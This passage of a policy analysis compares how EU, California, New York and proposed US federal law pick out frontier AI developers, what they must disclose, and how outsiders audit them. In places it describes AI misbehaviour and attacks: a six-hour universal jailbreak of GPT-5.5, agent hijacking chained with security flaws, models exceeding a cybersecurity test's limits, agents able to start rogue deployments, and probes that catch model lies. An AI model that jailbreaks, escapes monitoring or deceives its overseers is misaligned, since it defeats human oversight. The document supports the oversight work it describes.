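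The main change in Rep. Lori Trahan's outline of 19 November is that it would let stricter state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. Her original bill would stop states imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, which next happens on 3 January 2027, so Trahan will probably have to introduce hers again. Democrats will then control the committee that handles it, but in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A regulator planning for 2027 should therefore work from the state laws.

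### Estimating whether a model crosses the line

Suppose a developer trains a model on 25,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is about the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip in 16-bit arithmetic. The chips average 35% of that speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. The run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The training compute is:

25,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP

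The run passes the EU's threshold after about 13 days and ends at about two-thirds of California's threshold of 10^26 operations. It would have to last about 132 days to reach California's.

An outsider might know the number of chips and the dates but not the utilisation. If utilisation could be anywhere between 30% and 55%, the estimate runs from 5.8 × 10^25 to 1.07 × 10^26, so the outsider can't tell whether the California law applies. The estimate also depends on the number format, because the same chip does about twice as many operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic and California counts operations regardless of their precision. Every estimate is well above the EU's threshold, so the uncertainty doesn't matter there. Outside estimates are good enough for models far from a threshold, but near one the regulator needs the developer's own logs.

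The two thresholds also count compute slightly differently. California counts later training as well as the original run. The EU counts cumulative training compute, and a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act includes other work that improves the model before deployment, such as generating synthetic training data.

The EU and California thresholds also have different legal effects. A model that meets the EU threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its capabilities and number of business users. California's law uses its threshold to define which models it covers, so a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the law regardless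 of its capabilities.

### Why a compute threshold ages badly

Compute is useful as a first test because it is available early, excludes nearly every company in the economy, and tracks capability fairly well at the frontier, as Mertens and colleagues found.

Compute thresholds become outdated because a fixed amount of compute produces more capability every year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that efficiency triples annually. At that rate, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027 and about 4 × 10^24 in 2028, which is below even the EU's threshold. A developer could then sell a model that is as dangerous as one the law covered in 2025 but is not covered itself.

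DeepSeek-R1, which Grogan rates at least as highly as OpenAI's o1, may already be an example. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, its reported training cost of $6m would buy 3 million chip-hours. With the chip speed and utilisation used above, that comes to about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This estimate is crude, but the true figure would have to be about two and a half times as high to reach the EU's threshold, and more than 26 times as high to reach California's.

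Lawmakers could respond by lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more ordinary models as training runs grow. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires an Under Secretary of Commerce to review the thresholds at least every two years and to take account of gains in efficiency, but allows the official only to raise them. An Under Secretary who concluded that smaller models had become dangerous could not lower the thresholds to cover them. A power to raise or lower the thresholds would be better, together with an EU-style power to designate particular models below them.

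### Later training, longer answers and smaller copies

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks many times and adjusts it according to how well each attempt scored. If the developer in the example above adds 4 × 10^25 FLOP of this training, the total rises to about 1.08 × 10^26, which is over California's threshold. The law covers this kind of training but leaves unclear how to count its compute, since most of it can go into generating attempts, and the definition does not mention attempts that the developer discards. A model may also cross the threshold months after release, through an update that keeps its name.

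Another company may do the extra training. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model above, that is about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Skilful fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards can use far less compute, so this threshold misses some modifications that matter for safety.

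Inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer, does not count toward any of these thresholds. A developer can get better results without more training compute by letting a model reason ten times longer, or by having it answer a question ten times and keeping the best attempt. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, partly deals with this gap. According to Kwon and Casper, a developer who signs it must reassess a model when inference compute increases or the model gets new tools. But this requirement applies only to models that already count as having systemic risk.

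Distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers, creates a wider gap. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, then uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to generate its answers and train a small model on them. The small model may come close to the large one on many tasks, yet it is below both thresholds. If the same firm makes both models, California's regulators are already watching the firm, but the duties for frontier models don't apply to the small one. If a different firm buys the answers through the large model's public service, the law may not cover that firm at all.

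### Revenue as a filter

Accountants already audit revenue, and officials need no technical knowledge to read it. A revenue test also spares universities and small companies the cost of compliance. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, made this case when he said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A Utah bill also combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a revenue threshold of $500m. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

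The objection to using revenue is that a company can build a dangerous model before it sells anything. In California, a start-up that raises $3bn from investors, trains a model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP and earns $20m in revenue would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would therefore escape the heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework.

The FRONTIER Act partly fixes this by setting spending thresholds. Its "large" tier requires at least $1bn of AI development spending over the previous 36 months, or about $28m a month. OpenAI expected to spend about 500 times that each month on compute and infrastructure alone. The "very large" tier starts at $10bn, and its members would need continuing outside assessment. But the large tier also requires more than $50m of revenue over the same period, and the very large tier more than $5bn, so the start-up above would still fall outside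 both. Dropping the revenue condition from the large tier would cover the start-up, and a company that has spent $1bn on AI can afford to comply.

Two details of the bill's text would also need attention. The bill counts affiliates' revenue and spending so that a company cannot stay below the thresholds by using subsidiaries, but it defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this means a parent that owns a laboratory directly is not its affiliate. This looks like a drafting slip, though a company just below a threshold would have reason to rely on it. Development spending also includes security and evaluation, so a firm spending close to $1bn could stay below the threshold by testing less. That would hardly tempt the largest developers, but it gives growing firms the wrong incentive.

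### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A regulator could cover any model that tests show has a dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack without help, regardless of compute or money. This criterion is closest to what the public cares about, and it would cover small distilled models as well as large ones.

If regulators choose models by their dangerous capabilities, somebody has to test a model before the regulator knows whether it has the power to require tests. If developers do the testing, those who look least carefully will find the fewest dangerous capabilities and escape the regime. A model may also do poorly only because the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. And no one can apply the test to a model that is still in training, whereas a compute estimate is available on the first day.

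A model's behaviour also depends on where it works, so a capability test in one setting can be a poor guide to another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small vending business. After improvements, it did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish for the machine.

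Capability tests therefore work better as a second stage. Officials can use compute or spending to identify a few dozen models, then test those and any smaller model that researchers or customers report as unusually capable.

### Regulating the firm as a whole

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should apply to the company developing frontier AI, rather than to each model that exceeds a compute threshold. They suggested that one possible test is whether a company spends a large sum on AI research and development each year. The duties of a company that qualifies would cover how it runs its whole AI business. Bank supervisors similarly examine how a bank manages risk as well as its individual loans.

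An entity-based rule suits the risks described in the earlier sections, because commercial commitments, weak reviewers and competition for chips are features of a firm and affect all its models at once. It also avoids arguments about whether reinforcement learning took a model over a threshold, or whether a small model derived from a large one counts separately. Gardhouse and colleagues do not discuss the proposal at length, but their conclusion is consistent with it. They expect rules built around individual models or systems to fail for agents, whose risks arise from what they do in real settings.

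Spending is an imperfect proxy for danger, though. A company might spend $1bn on recommending films, while a small laboratory distils a capable model for a few million dollars. Companies can also move work to a partner, so the law must carefully define what counts as part of the firm. Officials would still need to know which models the firm has so that someone can test them.

On balance, the firm is a better unit to monitor than the model for the largest developers, who account for most of the frontier and have the most complicated internal operations. For small developers the model is the better unit, because the danger is likely to come from a single model. The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches by considering spending only if the developer has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations. A regime could instead start with spending, and keep a compute threshold and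 a power of designation for everyone else. The main drawback would be covering some heavy spenders that build nothing dangerous, but officials could exempt them on request.

### Models used only inside the firm

Internal deployment is the hardest case for all these tests, because a model can exceed every threshold without triggering the duties that depend on a release. California does not require a developer that shelves a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, to publish a transparency report on it, even if the developer's staff still use the model every day.

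Kwon and Casper compare how the main regimes treat models that companies use internally. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply when a provider places a model on the market, and it is unclear whether a company that only uses its own model has done that. However, the AI Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and one of its recitals adds that a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into such a system. Since developers normally connect internal models to their code and tools, Kwon and Casper think most internal models in real use would be covered. A model that researchers only study might not be.

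The Act also exempts systems made solely for scientific research and development. A developer might claim this exemption for a model that writes its training code. Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up commercial development is not purely scientific research. This seems right, but the question remains untested.

California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party, and add separate provisions on internal use. A large developer must review its assessments of catastrophic risk when deciding to deploy a model or to use it "extensively" inside the firm, but neither law defines "extensively". Some firms clearly use AI extensively already. Kwon and Casper, for example, cite a claim by Dario Amodei that AI wrote about 90% of Anthropic's code. It is harder to identify when extensive use begins. Suppose 40 engineers try a new model in January, 400 use it in March,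 and by May it launches training runs with little supervision. Nobody made a single decision to deploy it, and the firm can choose which month counts as the start of extensive use.

A model may also change while regulators are monitoring it. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a firm assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. Each change may be too small to meet the firm's own criteria for an update, but together they have produced a substantially different system by March. Regulators who list a model once and then watch it under that name may not notice that the system has changed.

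New York's law applies only to models with some connection to the state, so it might not cover a model that a firm uses only at its Californian offices. But large developers must register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and must renew the registration every two years. California has no register, so its officials must work out which firms its law covers. New York officials can use their register to see which developers to ask, but it does not list the developers' internal models.

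The FRONTIER Act drops the word "extensively". A large developer's framework would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally at all, and the government could suspend internal use in an emergency. Regulators working under the existing wording could define extensive use by what a model is allowed to do instead of how many people use it. A model that can change production code, launch training runs or give instructions to other models would count from the day it received that permission. An inspector could check that date in the firm's computer records more easily than a manager's judgement that use had become extensive. The definition would miss a model that staff only consult for advice, however heavily they rely on it, so officials would also need a threshold for the volume of use.

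## Deciding what firms must disclose

Once a law covers a developer, officials can require it to state which dangers it tests for, what it found and how it decides to release a model. These statements prove nothing by themselves, but outsiders can check them. California's law also aims to give legislators evidence they can use to write the next law. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, explains that legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore lets firms design their own safety practices and makes them disclose the evidence.

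### What firms must publish or file

Developers of the largest models face five main kinds of disclosure in Europe, California and, from January 2027, New York.

| Document | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers in California and New York; signatories of the EU Code of Practice) | Kept up to date, with a yearly review in California | The public in the two states; the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed |
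| Transparency report on a model (California) | Before or at the release of a new or substantially changed model | The public |
| Model report (EU Code) | By the time the model goes on the market | The AI Office, with a public summary where needed |
| Summary of risk from internal use (large developers in California and New York) | Normally every three months | State officials only |
| Disclosure statement (large developers in New York) | Before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, and every two years | The state's new AI office |

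California requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it manages the risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its controls. The law sets no minimum standard for any of this. It penalises a developer that departs from its framework but allows the developer to rewrite it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, by publishing an explanation.

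The EU's model report is more detailed. It covers the evaluation results, why the developer considers the risk acceptable, and how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including in building or testing other models. Developers must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. A developer can submit a report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith and it has sent an interim version. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025. Firms that don't sign must show the Commission in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

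California requires developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose. A developer that has done little assessment can therefore submit a summary with little in it. In New York, developers register with the state by filing a disclosure statement, which mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts.

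Congress has passed nothing similar, but Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported a Senate measure in September that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

### Public or confidential

Researchers and journalists can find mistakes in a public report that an overworked official would miss, and customers can use the report to choose a supplier. Publication can also reassure rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back only if they can find out soon enough that a competitor has secretly sped up.

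A confidential filing can include details that would help a thief or a competitor, such as how a firm monitors its models for misbehaviour. It may also be more candid. METR has warned that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely. Publishing some figures could also speed up a race between developers. For example, a developer that learns that a competitor has doubled the computing power it devotes to automated research may feel obliged to do the same.

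If everything is kept secret, outsiders cannot judge either the firms or the regulator. An executive order of June 2026 asked American developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, published in September, the White House had finished its framework for these reviews but kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the firms have to publish the results or say who took part. OpenAI announced that it had submitted its Astra model, but if another developer had declined, the public might not have found out.

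Officials sometimes propose publishing industry averages as a compromise, but when there are only a few firms, an average can hide the one that matters most. If five developers use an average of 5% of their computing power for safety research, four of them could be using 6% and the fifth 1%.

It seems best for firms to publish anything that is harmless for competitors to see, including dates, the names of the tests and the process for approving a release, and to file compute figures and details of safeguards confidentially with regulators. The confidential filing achieves very little unless regulators have enough technical staff to read it.

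### Free text or a form

California lets each developer organise its framework as it likes. This suits a field where test methods change every few months and firms know more than officials about what to measure. But when a framework omits a subject, a reader can't easily tell whether the developer thought it unimportant, overlooked it or found it embarrassing.

When developers must fill in a standard form, readers can see where they have given little detail. The European Commission already uses such a form for another duty, the public summary of a model's training data. Answers are harder to compare when firms run different tests. A score of 40% on one firm's hacking test may indicate more danger than 70% on another's. OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation includes transparency reports that can be compared with one another, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance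 of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the methods for producing them do not yet exist.

The objection applies much less to facts about the process than to test scores. Any developer can say when it began testing, which planned tests it skipped and who approved the launch. A short form for those facts, with free text for the technical findings, would avoid most of the difficulty. The form should accept "not assessed" as an answer, because a developer that did no assessment and cannot say so will probably write something vague.

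### One model or the whole firm

When a firm reports on a single model, outsiders can test its claims against that model. But the firm's models share reviewers, computing power and launch schedules, so someone reading ten separate model reports could miss that the same three people had approved all ten releases within a fortnight.

Neither kind of report deals well with products that several companies build together. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the problem of many hands. The developer knows how its model behaves in tests, the company that builds the product decides which tools to connect it to, and the customer gives it the task. Rules that rely on the developer's disclosure tell regulators only what the developer knows, so the company that builds the product may need reporting duties of its own.

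Regulators must also choose when firms report. A report due at release is easy to enforce because everyone can see the release, but it comes too late to influence the decision to release and misses models that stay inside the firm. Regular filings cover those models, but a quarterly report can be almost three months out of date. The usual solution is to combine a fixed schedule with a duty to report large changes immediately. However, the developer decides what counts as a large change, and a busy firm will tend to decide that none of its changes qualify.

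### Models that build other models

The gap in the rules is widest for internal deployment. California's law and the EU Code both touch on it, but neither specifies what developers should disclose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions to fill this gap. Its definition of internal deployment includes any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use the same model. A definition limited to unreleased models would leave out a public model that also writes the firm's training code.

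The questions cover what the models can do, what the firm uses them for, which safeguards it has and who is in charge of them. Four have priority because the answers would be useful and cost the firm little:

- What worrying behaviour does the firm monitor for, and what will it do if it sees some?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- Which safeguards apply to the internal models?
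- What share of changes to the training process for frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

Charnock and colleagues recommend a separate report on internal use every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly. Adding a section to each released model's report would be more convenient for the firm, but would omit internal work unconnected with that release. The public would get a summary, and regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details. To limit the burden, the length of each report could depend on how much the risk had changed. Charnock and colleagues do not estimate what the reports would cost, and they acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify them.

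DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on 26 October that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, had proposed giving the federal government a closer view of how firms use AI to develop new models. ARI's blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, describes such a scheme in detail. It mainly argues that automated research could advance faster than regulators can revise their standards, while human oversight shrinks as automation grows. Firms hold most of the evidence on whether this is happening.

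ARI bases its proposal on American securities law, under which listed companies file quarterly accounts and report major events within four business days. Developers would file quarterly figures on automated research and report any material shift within four business days. The figures would include the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of the models' output that a person had examined. Most of the filing would stay confidential, but firms would publish summaries of the part on safety, testing and oversight. Firms would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but not for a truthful disclosure alone.

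The share of AI-made changes that people check can fall even while people check more of them. Suppose that in one quarter AI agents make 2,000 changes to a firm's training code and people check 300 of them, or 15%. If the agents make 10,000 changes in the next quarter and people check 500, the reviewers have checked two-thirds more changes than before, but only 5% of the total.

Securities law could supply some of this information without any new AI law. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that American financial regulators require reports on AI's material impacts, and proposes ending the exemption that lets large private firms avoid public reporting. Anthropic's prospectus supports this approach, because it revealed computing commitments that no AI law requires the firm to disclose. However, securities law exists to protect investors, and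 a danger to other people may not be material to a company's share price until the company has to pay for it.

### Signs that a firm is hurrying

A regulator who wants to know whether commercial pressure is affecting safety work could ask firms for a few facts that they already have or could easily record. None of the laws in the table above requires firms to disclose any of these facts in full.

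| Indicator | What it could reveal | Nearest legal requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of computing power for research, customers and safety | Whether customer demand is squeezing safety work | EU documentation gives the compute used to train a model, but not how the firm divides its chips |
| Days between the finished model and its release | Whether testing time is shrinking | California's report gives the release date; EU documentation adds the training time |
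| Tests waived or cut short | Whether exceptions have become routine | The EU model report must justify going ahead, without a list of waivers |
| Who approved the release, and who objected | Whether testers have real authority | Frameworks describe the process, without naming anyone for each release |
| Share of AI-made changes that a person reviews | Whether oversight is keeping up with automation | None |

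Officials should define each figure carefully. Suppose a firm had 100,000 chips last year and used 5,000 of them, or 5%, for safety research. This year it has 150,000 chips and uses 6,000 for safety research. The firm can truthfully announce a 20% increase in chips used for safety research, although their share has fallen to 4%. Officials should ask for both the number and the share, and for a consistent definition of safety research.

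*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI is automating its own development and how that affects oversight. It recommends that governments collect four of them confidentially, including the distribution of computing power and the extent to which AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model. To report the distribution of computing power, developers would first need to build systems that classify what their chips are doing. The measures were not designed to detect haste, and none covers waived tests or the time between training and release.

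The number of days before release can also be misleading. Developers test early versions during training, so a short gap between the final version and release may be harmless, and a small late correction to the model would restart the count. It would help to ask firms when they chose the launch date, when testing for dangerous capabilities began, and when they last changed the model. Suppose a firm's managers decide on 3 March to launch on 1 April. Testing starts on 20 March, and the firm stops changing the model on 25 March. The testers had 12 days in total and seven with the version that customers received, and the managers had chosen the launch date before seeing any results. If the previous launch allowed 40 days for testing, an official has good reason to ask what changed.

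The same measure works for internal use. Anthropic disclosed that it allowed 24 hours for testing whether Claude Mythos Preview would misbehave before its staff began to use the model widely. That figure gives outsiders more to ask about than several pages on the firm's commitment to safety would, and they can compare it with the figure for the next model.

Waivers, or decisions to skip a planned test, are the easiest indicator to hide. A firm that expects criticism for skipping a test can remove it from the plan beforehand and report that it waived nothing. A regulator can make this harder by requiring the firm to submit its plan before testing starts, then comparing the plan with the final report. Penalising each waiver would be a mistake, because some tests are redundant and staff would soon relabel waivers. Regulators would do better to look for a test that the firm has waived for several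 releases in a row, with the same executive approving each time.

### Vague frameworks, late reports and silence

The frameworks that firms have published are mostly thin. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that rates developers' risk management, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A firm that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so developers could improve considerably without devising new practices. Most firms did not state numerically how much risk they would accept, or say at what point they would pause development. The criteria reflect SaferAI's view of good practice, and a low score does not prove that a firm behaves badly.

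Vague wording makes a framework hard to enforce. In February 2026 *Fortune* reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was complying with the law. Both readings were possible. If a developer both writes a rule and decides what it meant, a breach will be difficult to prove in court.

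Reports have also been late, even when firms had promised them. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short safety report 22 days later. xAI published its report on Grok 4 about six weeks after launching the model that July. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. California's law now requires the report by the day of release, but exempts access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a firm could try to avoid the deadline by describing an early public release as a test.

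*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the newest broad measurement of openness. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclose their training data, computing power and how their models are used. Seven companies supplied their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), and the researchers compiled the other six, including those for Anthropic and xAI. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

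Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made others stricter and included four companies for the first time. Leaving out two of the newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, raises the average only to about 45, so those two do not account for the decline, but it is unclear from these figures how much the stricter indicators lowered the scores. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than most do, though IBM is not competing at the frontier and has less to lose by disclosing. The scores predate California's law, which took effect the following month.

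In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues used a detailed scoring guide to rate 16 companies' public statements and conduct against the eight commitments that companies made from 2023. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The researchers could count only what was public, so a company with excellent security that said nothing about it would also have scored zero. The study is therefore better evidence that companies disclosed little than that they broke their commitments.

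Omissions matter most for internal models, because outsiders have no product to compare with the report. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, since officials can use a published framework against a firm whose claims turn out to be false. But this deters firms only if someone can discover the truth. A developer that leaves a risky internal model out of its summary is unlikely to be caught while only its employees know the model exists.

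## Checking firms' claims from outside

Firms will make careless or false disclosures if nobody outside can catch them. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, who had recently helped to found Anthropic, argued that governments should do much of the checking themselves. They reasoned that AI changes faster than governments can write rules for it, so governments should build permanent teams to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect people. Officials could then notice a dangerous capability or a harmful product early, and would rely less on what firms chose to tell them.

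Measuring AI models is politically easier than regulating them, because it commits nobody to a particular rule. But it requires access to the models, and the most worrying ones may now exist only inside a few firms, so a government team needs legal authority or the firm's consent. Other outsiders have also begun to do some of the measuring.

| | Government institute | Auditor hired by the firm | Evaluator embedded in the firm |
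|---|---|---|---|
| Example | UK AI Security Institute, US CAISI | The yearly audits that Illinois will require | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | The firm | The firm, donors or both |
| Main strength | No commercial tie, and access to secret intelligence | Can check the same records against the same standard each year | Can see unreleased models and talk to staff |
| Main weakness | Usually cannot insist on access | Wants the firm to hire it again | Sees what the firm allows, and may grow close to it |

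### Government institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its American equivalent became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the same year. Both test models under voluntary agreements with developers.

In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless, but it then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent itself, and this worked about half the time. This is a good result for government testing,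 but OpenAI wanted such flaws found as much as CAISI did, and an institute's independence matters more when its findings would delay a launch.

In April 2026, the UK institute's experts needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way of getting round the model's safeguards that works on any request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. Officials can check any test report for this weakness by comparing the version tested with the version released.

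Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access to the model. A firm that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The office therefore does not have to rely on firms volunteering access, but it still needs staff who know what to ask for.

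Outside evaluators can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation, because anyone can download them. METR's web page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its tests of OpenAI's models as partnerships, while its 2025 test of models from DeepSeek and Qwen had no company involvement.

Outside testing can also cause harm. On 3 August 2026 the UK institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had gone beyond the limits of a routine cybersecurity evaluation. Anyone who tests such models needs containment as good as the developer's, and perhaps better.

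### How much access an audit needs

Auditors usually ask to see inside a model, and firms usually refuse, to protect trade secrets and users' privacy. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied access together with two other things an auditor needs, data and compute. They measured data as the number of queries the auditor can put to the model, and compute as the size of the program that analyses the answers.

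The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit using many combinations of the three resources. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's answer, and at the next level it also received the probabilities behind the answer. Higher levels added the model's hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between the question and the answer.

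The first audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and his colleagues trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes and measured how far the probe's estimates were from the true gaps. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An auditor who can collect enough answers has little need to look inside the model, because a fairness gap is a property of the answers.

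The second audit tested whether an auditor could catch a developer who secretly returned the model's answer to a different query from the one the auditor sent. The researchers scored probes on how well they separated honest answers from false ones, from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). Probes given only the answers stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries or the amount of compute. Access to the probabilities added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little further gain.

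The third audit looked for lies by four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe given 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scored 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, a probe scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger never added more than 0.035.

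The results of that last audit depended heavily on the kind of lie. With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. For two of the models, the probes did no better than chance on one of the new kinds. Extra data sometimes made the probes worse on new kinds, probably because they learned the peculiarities of the first kind. An auditor who reports that a lie detector found nothing should also report which kinds of lie it was trained on.

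Two of the study's three audits used tiny models built for the purpose, and some results show the best of 64 attempts on the test data, which overstates how well every combination of access, data and compute works. Its conclusion is still useful to someone writing an audit rule. Goyal and his colleagues recommend specifying all three together for each purpose, because a firm that will not open its model can sometimes offer more queries instead. That did not work in the cheating audit, where no number of queries made up for seeing only the answers. A rule should leave room for negotiation about fairness tests, but much less when the auditor is checking whether the firm is telling the truth.

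The number of queries an auditor can make also matters for detecting rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, an auditor who can run it 300 times has a 26% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, while one who can run it 3,000 times has a 95% chance. An auditor with perfect access to the model's internals could easily miss it if their computing budget is small.

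### Evaluators inside the firm

METR has already done some work of this kind. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It had more non-public information and editorial independence than in its earlier evaluations. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge, but not to make one hard to stop. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) confirms that it had access to the four firms' most capable internal models. Using one method at four firms also lets outsiders compare them, which is harder when each firm negotiates its own assessment.

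Embedding goes further, because the evaluators work on the firm's premises for weeks or months. In the September essay that made the idea popular, Amodei offered outside evaluators the right to publish and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic also announced in September that Accenture, a consulting firm, would do embedded evaluation. This choice is awkward because the two companies had set up a joint business group in December 2025 to sell Anthropic's model to large organisations.

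On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the safety or inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the protocols. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes many of the terms, and Transluce has published its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

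| Assessor | What it checks | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. A broader look at monitoring is still under negotiation | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, after redaction |
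| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | Whether OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults are any good | A handful of models, including at least one internal model, with their raw reasoning; selected tests and transcripts | A report under its own editorial control, after redaction, with nothing on internal-only models |
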